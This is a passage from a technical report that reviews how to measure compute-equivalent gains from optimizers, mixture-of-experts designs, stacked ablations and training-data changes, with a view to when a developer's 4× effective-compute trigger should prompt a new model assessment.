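The most thoroughly checked recent claim is about Muon, an optimizer introduced in 2024. Unlike AdamW, which treats each parameter separately, Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out its update so that learning does not concentrate in a few directions.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, compared the Muon optimizer with AdamW in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025). The team trained five models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters with each optimizer, using 8.9 billion to 38.9 billion tokens. They searched for the best AdamW settings and reused them for Muon, whose updates they had rescaled to match AdamW's in size. They then fitted a curve to each optimizer's results and concluded that Muon needs about 52% of the FLOP that AdamW needs to reach the same loss, a gain of 1.9×.

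The researchers had to fix Muon to get this result. Its advantage shrank as they moved to larger models and more data, a problem that smaller runs alone would not have revealed. They traced it to parameters that kept growing during training. Adding weight decay, which steadily pulls parameters towards zero, restored the advantage on a model with 800 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

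Liu and colleagues' experiments cover only a factor of 16 in compute, up to about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Their fitted exponents are 0.052 for Muon and 0.054 for AdamW, so the curves slowly converge. Extending the curves to 10²⁵ FLOP reduces Muon's gain from 1.9× to about 1.3×. Because the exponents are given to only three decimals, rounding alone could put the extrapolated gain anywhere from 1.1× to 1.6×.

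Other groups found smaller gains. Wen and colleagues measured about 1.4× for Muon at 130 million parameters and only 1.1× at 1.2 billion. From fits to 16 runs, they predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. Their measure is slightly different, though, because they held model size fixed and asked how many more tokens AdamW would need, while Liu and colleagues compared balanced models. Wen and colleagues also found that gains grew with the amount of data per parameter, and that another optimizer overtook Muon when that amount was high. A developer that trains small models on a lot of data therefore needs a ladder of models trained with similarly large amounts of data per parameter.

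*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues suspected that researchers were adjusting the settings wrongly as models grew, and derived rules for how the learning rate and weight decay should change with the network's width and depth. With these rules, Muon and two related optimizers kept a gain of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the gain quickly vanished as the models grew. Qiu and colleagues also consider Liu and colleagues' rescaling incorrect. Their result suggests that the shrinking gain is at least partly due to poor tuning, but it does not explain why Moonshot's figure is higher than theirs.

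Two later studies do not settle the question. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) estimates Muon's gain as 1.55× at one loss within the range of its runs, and 2.01× for a modified version. Repeatedly resampling the runs and refitting the curves gave a confidence interval of 1.49× to 1.63× for the first estimate. That interval excludes both 1.4× and 1.9×, so results differ between laboratories by more than the statistical error within one of them. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that Muon's advantage over AdamW narrows with scale, while the savings from a new optimizer called ADANA grow with model size, up to around 40%.

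Another paper, titled *Muon* (2025), does match Moonshot's result, with Muon needing 48% to 52% of AdamW's FLOP at every size tested. But it used Moonshot's rescaling and, like Moonshot, reused AdamW's settings, so it is not a fully independent check on the tuning. Batch size, the amount of text the optimizer processes at each step, may account for some of the remaining differences between results. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) finds that Muon's advantage is greatest with large batches, and Wen and colleagues attribute much of their disagreement with another benchmark to batch size.

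Evidence from larger runs is thin. Liu and colleagues trained two copies of a mixture-of-experts model, one with Muon and one with AdamW, to 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. The Muon copy scored 37.2 against 29.3 on a coding test, 60.4 against 60.2 on MMLU, and 43.2 against 45.3 on a set of hard reasoning tasks. These scores come from partway through a longer run, and they can't be converted into a compute saving without runs of the same design at several sizes. Several developers have since adopted Muon. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, with a variant of it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as other users. So many developers probably wouldn't have switched if Muon were worse than AdamW above 7 billion parameters, but we can't tell from their adoption whether the gain is 1.2× or 2×.

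If a developer switches from AdamW to Muon and also uses 2.5 times as much compute, the estimated multiple of effective compute is 2.8× with the gain from Wen and colleagues' largest models and 4.8× with Moonshot's.

### Mixture-of-experts designs

Claims for mixture-of-experts models vary more widely. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fits a formula for the efficiency advantage of these models over dense ones, which use all their parameters on every token. In this formula, the advantage depends mainly on the share of parameters active on each token, and it grows with the compute budget. The researchers fitted the formula to designs with an advantage below 6×, and it accurately predicted the designs above 6×. Most extrapolations are not tested this well, but the researchers' forecasts are for a budget of 10²² FLOP, which is still some way from the scale of a frontier run.

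Gundlach and colleagues use a rough 2× gain for mixture-of-experts models, but this figure is based on smaller gains. One study found slightly less than 2×, and a comparison at equal compute suggests much less. A third study reported more but did not hold compute equal. Researchers have since found better ways to choose the number of experts as models grow, which may account for part of the difference. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) argues from theory that adding experts can sometimes change mainly the constants of the scaling law and leave the exponents unchanged, in which case the gain would hardly grow with scale.

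Ladders of small models are a poor way to compare a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one. Gundlach and colleagues left mixture-of-experts models out of their experiments because such models are hard to build and measure at a few million parameters, where routing tokens evenly to experts is difficult. A developer moving from a dense model to a mixture of experts would have to start its ladder at a size where routing works properly, and tune the share of active parameters at each size as carefully as the learning rate.

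## Ablation experiments on single changes, and what happens when their gains are multiplied

A developer that can't afford to train a ladder of models for the whole new recipe can instead measure each improvement separately in a small experiment and multiply the gains. The product is right only if each change gives the same gain whether or not the others are present. If a new optimizer gives a 1.4× gain, an architecture change 1.5× and a better position encoding 1.3×, the estimate for the new recipe is about 2.7×. Research teams usually test each change before adopting it, so the developer may already have these numbers.

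### Measuring one change at a time

In an ablation, researchers take a complete recipe, swap one component for an older or simpler one, train both versions, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. The ratio is that component's compute-equivalent gain.

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, which takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to train. For each variant they tried three learning rates, and more if the default was not the best. They compared the variants at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached, so one bad variant can mean that all of them are compared at a very weak level of performance.

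| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

Normalization keeps the numbers passing through the network at a steady size, and RMSNorm is a simpler method than LayerNorm. Position encoding gives the network the order of the tokens, and the activation function is the nonlinear step inside each layer.

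None of these changes gave a gain of as much as 2×, and all the measured changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, gave less than 10× at this scale. Estimates also vary between research groups, and others have put the gain from rotary encoding at 1.1× to 1.7×. Gundlach and colleagues expect this gain to depend on how much text the model reads at once, and their models read only 128 tokens.

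### 7.9× measured, 21.7× predicted

To test whether the separate gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compared their modern Transformer with the Retro Transformer from the scaling experiments, which undoes four of these changes at once. The separate gains multiply to 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33×. They then compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM. The separate gains, including the one from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, multiply to 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

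Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so nearly all of the error comes from the four changes within the Transformer. But the size of the error depends on how the researchers measured the combined gain. They took the 1.33× and 7.9× from fitted scaling curves, while each ablation used a model of only one size. When they compared individual training runs instead, the modern Transformer was 2.7× more efficient than the Retro Transformer. By that measure, multiplying the four separate gains overstates the combined gain by a factor of only 1.3.

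Gundlach and colleagues explain the gap by imagining a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts weren't designed for it. Blaming the whole loss on the engine would overstate how much engines have improved, and repeating the test with every other part would count the same misfit many times. The parts of a training recipe also depend on each other. Adam helps Transformers, for example, but the best LSTMs mostly used other optimizers.

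A made-up case with two changes, A and B, shows how the error arises:

| Recipe | Compute needed to reach the target loss |
|---|---|
| Old recipe | 100 |
| Old recipe with A only | 90 |
| Old recipe with B only | 90 |
| New recipe, with both | 50 |

If changes A and B together cut the compute needed for a given performance from 100 units to 50, the true gain is 2×. Removing either change alone from the new recipe raises the compute to 90, so each appears to give a 1.8× gain. Multiplying these gives about 3.2×, which is too high because the benefit that needs both changes is counted twice.

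But if the developer adds each change to the old recipe instead, it measures a gain of 1.1× for each and predicts a total of 1.2×. Multiplying separate gains can therefore underestimate the total as well as overestimate it. The errors reverse when two changes solve the same problem. If either A or B alone brought the compute down to 55, adding each one to the old recipe would predict 3.3×, and removing each one from the new recipe would predict 1.2×.

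Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates when deciding whether a new model needs an assessment. A team that tests each change separately against the old recipe and multiplies the gains could get a number well below the trigger, because it would miss a group of changes that only work well together. Gundlach and colleagues' result shows the risk of overestimates because they removed changes from a modern recipe.

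A developer can avoid this problem by making the changes in sequence and measuring each one against the recipe that includes all the earlier ones. In the example, A reduces the compute from 100 to 90 and B reduces it from 90 to 50, so the two gains multiply to exactly 2×. The order affects the gain attributed to each change but not the total. All the comparisons have to use the same target loss, and the total still applies only at the scale of the experiments.

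If only separate ablations are available, the developer can shrink the gains before multiplying them. Gundlach and colleagues did this when they combined historical gains, reducing each one by the same proportion on a log scale until the product matched the measured total. Turning 3.55× into 1.33× means raising each gain to the power 0.22, which reduces the 1.87× for normalization to 1.15×. They were less strict with the changes they couldn't test. They multiplied the measured 7.9× by rough figures from other research for mixture-of-experts designs (2×), datasets (3×) and tokenizers (1.6×) to get 75.8×.

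### Adding changes to a plain model

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added changes to a plain model. They call an innovation compute-dependent if it helps little or hurts at small scale but gives large gains with more compute, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale. They classified seven innovations and estimated their gains from published work. They tested five of them in nanoGPT, a small open-source program for training models like GPT-2, using models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

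| Innovation | Class | Gain estimated from published work | Measured, 50 million | Measured, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20–50× | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | dependent | 7–11× | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | about 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
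| Layer normalization | independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| The last three together | | | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Three of these change attention, the part of a Transformer in which each token draws information from earlier ones. In sparse attention, each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. Multi-query attention shares part of the calculation to save memory, mainly when people use the finished model. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic while moving less data around the chip, so it saves time but not FLOP.

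Multiplying the separate gains here slightly overestimates the combined gain. The product of the last three is 3.65× at the smaller size, where the measured gain is 3.48×, and 1.92× at the larger size, where it is 1.80×. The overestimate is only 5% to 7%, perhaps because FlashAttention barely affects the loss per step, which leaves only two changes that could interfere with each other. It would be risky to assume that the overestimate would be this small for twenty changes.

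The combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which is hard to reconcile with the label "compute-independent". Short training may be part of the reason, since every run stopped after 50,000 steps and the researchers say the full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge. A developer that multiplied its physical compute by the smaller model's gain would have overestimated the larger model's effective compute by a factor of 1.9.

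The compute-dependent results are weaker evidence. Sparse attention and multi-query attention did better at the larger size than at the smaller one but never beat the plain model by this measure, so the experiment didn't show the large gains that would define the class. Their gains at the larger size also conflict with the reported losses. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and multi-query attention 3.535, both better than the plain model's 3.542, so by the method described neither gain should be below 1×.

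Estimates from published work often include the effects of more than the innovation itself. The 11× for mixture of experts comes from comparing the GPU hours of DeepSeek-V3 with those of Meta's Llama 3.1, which also differed in chips, data and much of the recipe. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider an estimate of 7× more reliable. The 7× for sparse attention is how much faster the calculation ran, which can differ from the reduction in operations.

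### Records in the nanoGPT speedrun

A public competition provides a long series of changes measured in sequence. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released code that could train a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 in 45 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Volunteers have been cutting the time ever since, each building on the previous record. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record was down to 3 minutes by January 2025 and later fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Many of the latest improvements had appeared only in the project's own code.

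*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early records, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 7.8, and sorts them by type. Grouping its figures gives:

| Type of change | Records | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, such as skip connections and untied embeddings | 3 | 2.1× |
| Learning-rate tuning and rotary embeddings | 1 | 1.4× |
| The Muon optimizer and improvements to it | 2 | 1.4× |
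| Faster execution: parallelization, a software upgrade, a cheaper number format | 3 | 1.3× |

These factors multiply to the full 5.8× because each record builds on the one before. No single record improved the time by more than 1.5×, and several combined more than one change. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that architecture changes dominated the early records, that attention and parallelization dominated the middle ones, and that optimizers and low-level software have become more important since.

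METR also divides the total speedup, by then 31×, according to where the ideas came from. Ideas imported from elsewhere account for 6.7×, adapted ones for 3.0× and newly invented ones for 1.6×. Much of the 31× therefore comes from adding known improvements that the 2024 starting code lacked. A developer's last assessed model would already have most of these, so applying the speedrun's total or yearly pace to the gap between two of that developer's models would be a mistake. The contestants also choose changes that work at 124 million parameters, and some may help less at larger sizes.

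The 1.3× from faster execution saves time, which matters in a race, but it does not belong in an effective-compute multiple because the model performs much the same arithmetic and ends up no better.

### Compute multipliers, and hardware counted twice

The distinction between saving time and saving operations also matters when reading developers' statements. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the term "compute multipliers" for efficiency gains. A 2× multiplier lets a developer reach a given score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, often of about 1.2×, sometimes of about 2×, and occasionally of about 10×. He guessed that the total was about 4× a year.

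If most multipliers are small, they are hard to measure individually. On the example curve from earlier sections, a 1.2× gain lowers the loss by about 0.009. That is not much more than the 0.0064 difference that Wen and colleagues treated as negligible when comparing optimizer settings. A team that keeps every change that seems to help will keep some that only seemed to help by chance, so its measured gains will tend to be too high.

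Overlap between changes adds further error. If a developer doubles its physical compute and adopts four changes worth 1.2× each, multiplying these gains together gives 4.1×, just over a 4× trigger. If the changes overlap as much as the four Transformer changes did in Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, the multiple is 2.4×. With the smaller overlap in their individual runs, it is 3.5×.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that Amodei's 4× a year counts some hardware improvements twice. Byrnes notes that he has never trained a language model. His main example concerns utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that a training run achieves. Suppose a company runs at 60%, then buys more chips, and communication between them lowers utilisation to 40%. Its engineers get it back to 60%. They might call that a 1.5× multiplier, but utilisation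 is only back to its level before the company bought the extra chips.

If the company doubled its chips, it can do twice as much arithmetic in a month. Counting the chips as 2× and the engineering as a further 1.5× gives 3×.

Byrnes's other example is a new chip that can work efficiently with less precise numbers. Engineers adapt the training code so that the model performs almost as well, and the cost of training falls by a factor of 1.3. The engineers may attribute this saving to their code while outsiders attribute it to the chip. A forecaster who multiplies the two gains would then count the same saving twice.

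Amodei's wording partly supports Byrnes. He defines the multipliers in dollars, says new generations of hardware shift the curve too, and later refers to the 4× as the yearly fall in the "cost curve". That makes the 4× hard to use as a compute-equivalent gain, though it doesn't prove that Amodei counted anything twice. Double-counting would happen if somebody multiplied his figure by growth in computing power.

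Byrnes also argues that 4× a year is too high for algorithmic gains alone, because it would compound to about 16,000× over seven years. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and the correction of Kaplan's scaling rule, come to less than 10×. A commenter objected that Amodei had given a current rate, not one for all seven years, and Byrnes softened his wording. Another commenter listed many techniques in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Gundlach replied that their paper covers only the period up to mid-2023, so their ablations can't rule out larger gains since then.

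The same commenter, who said an AI model had drafted most of the comment, collected published utilisation figures. They include 30% for a 2019 run on a single chip, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 38% to 55% for large runs in 2024. Utilisation changed by less than a factor of two over these years, so it can't explain a large yearly gain. Much of the engineering probably goes into holding it steady as clusters grow.

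A developer comparing two of its own models can avoid this error by calculating physical compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. This formula counts the operations in the training run regardless of how fast the chips performed them, so the developer should leave any gain in utilisation out of the recipe's value. If it instead estimates compute from chip-hours and peak speed, it has to multiply by each run's utilisation. Lower-precision arithmetic needs no separate correction, because any harm it does to the model appears in the loss.

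### Splitting nanochat's 600-fold advantage

Byrnes tests his view on nanochat, a project in which Karpathy trained a model to match GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The training took about three hours on eight H100 processors and cost $73. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI's original run in 2019 cost about $43,000, nearly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that the factor might break down as follows:

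| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Part of effective compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | no |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× | no |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | yes |
| Better data | 8× | yes |

Byrnes gives a calculation only for the 6×, which is a 30% yearly improvement in operations per dollar compounded over seven years. He calls the other three factors plausible and says he did not check them in detail. He chose the four factors to multiply to a known total of 600, so overlap between them can make the individual factors wrong but not the total. When a developer predicts a total from separate gains, overlap can make the total wrong too.

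By this split, the 600× is a 40× gain in effective compute multiplied by a 15× gain from cheaper and better-used hardware. The 40× depends on the guess for how much hardware use improved. If it didn't improve, learning algorithms and data would have to account for 100×, and if it improved 5×, they would account for only 20×. A commenter on the post doubted that hardware use improved much, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on Google's TPU chips, which tend to reach high utilisation.

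The 8× gain from data is the largest factor and perhaps the hardest to generalise. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit, while nanochat was trained on educational text. Such text helps most on the knowledge and reasoning tests where nanochat had to match GPT-2, and the gain might be much smaller if measured by loss on ordinary web pages.

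## Changes of training data, and how the choice of test alters the multiple

Scaling ladders and ablations could not have checked Byrnes's guess about nanochat's data. They compare losses on a shared held-out text, which works only when both recipes train on the same data, because a model is best at predicting the kind of text it learned from. But developers often change the data between models.

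### Why loss stops working

If a developer tests each model on held-out text from its own training set, the model with the more predictable training set will get the lower loss, whatever it has learned. For example, a model trained on near-identical product listings would get a very low loss but be useless.

Testing both models on one shared text is fairer, but one of them will usually have seen more text like it. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large mixed corpus of that name, describes training identical 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal-sized samples of three corpora, after removing passages that overlapped with the tests. The researchers then tested the models on Wikipedia articles, on predicting the last word of a passage, and on the Pile itself, which favoured the model trained on it.

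Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, measured this advantage with 528 models trained on six corpora, from general web pages to pure code. They also tested each model on the corpora it had not trained on. Even when they extended the curves to unlimited model size and data, a model's loss on another corpus could stay well above that of a model trained on that corpus, including between two broad mixtures that looked alike. Models that had seen little or no code gained less and less on code as they got better at English.

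The floor in the inversion formula therefore depends on the training data as well as on the test text. If the old data was nearly all English prose and the new data adds a lot of code, the new model's loss on code may be below the floor that the old recipe would approach with unlimited compute. The formula then gives no multiple, and refitting the floor may not help, because even unlimited English prose may not be enough to match a model trained on a lot of code.

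Loss is still a good measure for changes that leave the training data alone, such as a new architecture or optimizer. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved copies of models at different points in training. Models with the same training data and similar loss did about equally well on other tasks, even when one was a Transformer and the other was Mamba, a very different design. Changing the data shifted the relation between loss and performance on other tasks substantially, and even removing duplicates from a corpus shifted it a little.

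A developer that has changed its data can instead match models on benchmark scores, by estimating how much compute the old data would need to reach the new model's score. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes one way to do this. The researchers trained 53 models of different sizes on each dataset and fitted a curve that predicts the loss on each benchmark's questions from model size and training tokens. They converted the predicted loss to accuracy and found how much compute each dataset needed to reach the same accuracy. This method avoids the problem of shared text, but the estimate depends on which benchmarks the developer chooses.

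### Seven years of recipes and data

In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Han published an experiment that separates the value of better data from that of better model recipes, meaning everything in a training recipe except the data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one open model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a model from the research institute Ai2. The corpora range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from a far larger web scrape.

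Patel and Han trained combinations of these from scratch at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, with the same tokenizer throughout. At each budget they tried several model sizes for each recipe and corpus and kept the one with the lowest held-out loss on that corpus, which is a fair test when only the size changes. They tuned the learning rate at five combinations of model size and data and fitted a formula for the rest. For OLMo-2 they used the settings that Ai2 had published for small models.

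They then scored every model on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Each point on their scaling plots averages at least three runs from different random starting points. To find a multiplier, they took the score that the 2019 reference reached at a given budget and found the smallest budget at which the newer combination's curve reached that score. If the reference needs 10¹⁹ FLOP and the newer combination first matches its score at 8.3 × 10¹⁷, the multiplier is 12×.

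| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| Better model recipe | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Both, measured together | 1.57× | about 15× |

Multiplying the two separate gains gives about 44× over six years, but the joint gain of 1.57× a year compounds to only about 15×. The range of one standard deviation around the joint gain, 1.49× to 1.65× a year, gives 11× to 20×, still far below 44×.

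The shortfall is surprising because Patel and Han found that data and recipes barely interact. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each, and the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variance in scores.

However, when two gains add in score, their compute multiples don't have to multiply. Suppose new data adds 6 points to a score and a new recipe adds 2 (invented figures). If each halving of compute lowers the score by 2 points, the data is worth three halvings, or 8×, and the recipe is worth one, or 2×. The combined 8 points are worth four halvings, or 16×, which is the product of the two multiples. But if the score drops faster at small budgets, by 4 points per halving after the third, the same 8 points are worth only three and a half halvings, or about 11×.

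The joint comparison is the most sensitive to this effect because it uses the new curve at the lowest compute. The 2025 combination needs about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the 2019 reference at 10¹⁹ FLOP, compared with about 3 × 10¹⁸ for the recipe gain alone. The joint gain would also be smaller if recipe improvements help less at small scale.

The 88% is also weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from one run per combination at a single budget, and it averages over the whole grid, while the joint gain depends on how the newest data and the newest recipe perform together. A bad interaction between those two could greatly reduce the joint gain while contributing little to the unexplained 12%.

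A developer that has changed both its data and its model recipe should therefore train the old combination and the new one and compare them directly. Multiplying Patel and Han's separate yearly gains for data and recipe gives 1.87×, while measuring the two changes together gives 1.57×. If the developer had also used 2.3 times as much compute, the multiple would be 4.3× by the first method and 3.6× by the second, so only the first estimate would exceed a 4× trigger.

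### Whether data gains hold up at scale

Patel and Han's largest runs used a millionth of the compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP run. They suspect that data quality matters less for large models, because a small model has little capacity and gains a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from a mixture of good and mediocre text. They also think recipe work was valuable mainly because it made much larger runs possible, which a small experiment can't show.

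*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* supports the first point with measurements. The best share of text to keep when filtering rose from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to 30% at 10²³. The researchers fitted this with a formula in which the share grows as the fourth root of compute. Extrapolated, the formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, where filtering would no longer help, though they warn that a different formula may fit better near 100%. They also found that the shift was much more gradual when they fixed the model's size and only added data, so a developer that trains small models on a lot of data may keep more of the gain from filtering.

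The old corpus may also be too small for the comparison. A balanced run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs nearly 6 trillion tokens, over 600 times the size of OpenWebText. Measuring what the 2019 data would achieve at that scale would require repeating the same text hundreds of times.

Rankings of datasets seem to change less with scale than the size of the gaps between them. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) trained models on ten versions of its data at three scales. Average scores at the smallest scale, 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, had a correlation of 0.885 with those at the largest, 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. For the intermediate scale, the correlation with the largest was 0.919. A small experiment can therefore indicate which dataset is better, but not necessarily by what factor.

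### Comparing datasets on three sets of tests

Li and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed and varied only the data. Their best dataset, DCLM-Baseline, keeps the 10% of filtered web text ranked highest by a simple classifier, which they trained to recognise text resembling instructions written for AI models and popular posts from a Reddit forum that explains things in plain language. The scores below cover a core set of 22 tasks, the academic exam MMLU, and an extended set of all 53 tasks. Core and extended scores are rescaled so that 0 means random guessing.

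| Model | Training tokens | Core | MMLU | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 7 billion parameters | 0.28 trillion | 41.9 | 37.3 | 24.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline, 7 billion | 0.14 trillion | 44.1 | 38.3 | 25.0 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 45.8 | 34.1 |
| DCLM-Baseline, 7 billion | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 15 trillion | 57.6 | 66.2 | 46.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline with code and maths, 7 billion | 2.6 trillion | 57.1 | 63.7 | 45.4 |

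The first pair is the cleanest comparison because Li and colleagues trained both models themselves. The DCLM-Baseline model used half as many tokens as the model trained on FineWeb-Edu, another filtered web corpus, and still did better, so its gain is more than 2× on all three measures.

In the second pair, Llama 2 trained on about seven times as many tokens as DCLM-Baseline. DCLM-Baseline beat it on MMLU, roughly matched it on the core tasks and trailed it on the extended tasks. DCLM-Baseline's multiplier over Llama 2 is therefore above 7× on MMLU, about 7× on the core tasks and below 7× on the extended tasks.

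Li and colleagues describe their final model as performing similarly to Llama 3 with 6.6 times less compute. Some of that 6.6× does not come from the data, because Llama 3 trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, a ratio at which extra tokens improve performance little. By the Hoffmann formula, the larger run is equivalent to only about 4× as much balanced compute as the smaller one. A developer using the performance reading of effective compute would therefore credit the data with about 4×, or somewhat less if it also counts the small gaps in score.

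An anomaly in Patel and Han's results also shows how much depends on the test. The Pile, which has 22 sources including medical papers, patents, court opinions and code, did much worse than the older and far smaller OpenWebText. They think this is because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions about everyday English web text. They expect the Pile to do better than OpenWebText at larger scales, where OpenWebText would run out.

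The other anomaly is GPT-NeoX, a newer model recipe than GPT-2. It scored below GPT-2 on OLMES at 10¹⁹ FLOP, although it had done better at the four smaller budgets and had a lower loss on held-out text from FineWeb-Edu. Patel and Han's explanation is noise in the OLMES scores, which is plausible because Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results suggest that the lower loss should have brought better results on other tasks too. Patel and Han add that tests of coding or problem solving would have produced very different multipliers and probably favoured different data.

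### Whether most progress comes from better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Researchers usually subtract the part of progress due to more compute and call the rest algorithmic. His main example is Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 model. He considers its architecture and training setup practically identical to those of Llama 2 from 2023, yet it performs far better.

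He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's data, which was larger and much closer to the skills that benchmarks measure. He compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam since birth, and Llama 2 to a child who has wandered in from the jungle. The drilled child does far better on the exam, but the other knows more about the jungle. Similarly, he suspects that Llama 2 knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008.

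Millidge gives no detailed evidence and calls his case "theoretically just vibes". To test it, he proposed training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on data from each year, using the same compute. Patel and Han have since run a version of that experiment with public data and small models, and their results, 12.0× against 3.7×, support him. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress may be due to better data. Millidge thinks algorithms' share of progress was already growing again by 2025, as developers adopted new architectures, Muon and reinforcement learning.

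Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the algorithmic gain from 2017 to 2023, on a log scale, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing, neither of which involves data. This need not contradict Patel and Han's 3.7×, because the two results measure different things. Patel and Han start from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and rebalance every recipe at every budget, so neither change can contribute to their figure. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text and compared them by loss, so their experiments could not detect a gain from better data.

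Anthropic's definition counts both kinds of gain alike, but gains from data usually vary more between tasks. A better optimizer tends to help with everything the model is learning, while better data helps mostly with tasks that resemble it. If Millidge is right about the old forum posts, Qwen3's multiple over Llama 2 is very large on exam questions but below 1× on trivia from 2008 forums.

### One trigger for several domains

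Suppose a developer adds a lot of code to its training data, and the new model has 2× the effective compute of the last assessed model when measured on a general mix of tests but 8× when measured on code (invented figures). If a new assessment is required only at 4× on the general mix, the old one still stands, including its tests of whether the model can help with cyberattacks, which are the tests most likely to be out of date.

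Real gains from data can be this uneven. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* proposes a way to select web pages that resemble benchmark questions. Training on the selected text gave an average 4.7× gain in effective compute over unfiltered text. But the gain was 10.4× on ARC-Easy (school science questions), 5.2× on MMLU, and only 1.8× on WinoGrande, which tests everyday language understanding. The researchers think selection works better for knowledge found in particular documents than for skills a model can pick up from almost any text. If they are right, a developer might see large and sudden gains in specialised technical knowledge, the kind that matters for biological weapons.

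Under Anthropic's plan to track a weighted combination of datasets, an 8× gain on code might not reach the 4× trigger. If code is one of four equally weighted domains and the other three are at 2×, the weighted geometric mean is 2.8×. Code would need half the total weight to raise the mean to 4×.

Averaging the losses before converting to compute can dilute the gain even more. With a scaling exponent of 0.1 in every domain and equal reducible losses, the result is again 2.8×. But if the reducible loss on code is half that of the other domains, perhaps because code is more predictable, code's share of the average is smaller than its weight, and the result is 2.4×. Two developers with the same model, tests and weights could therefore report different multiples if they average at different stages.

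Calculating a separate multiple for each domain avoids this, provided the developer also fits a separate curve for each domain. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the exponents of different corpora differ by up to about 13%. An exponent wrong by that much would turn the 8× for code into anything from about 6× to 11×.

The developer can then reassess if any single domain reaches the trigger. This rule will cause some unnecessary assessments, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. But averaging the estimates may hide a large gain in the one domain that made the assessment necessary. No rule will detect a gain in a domain the developer doesn't test.

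### Saturated tests and training aimed at the test

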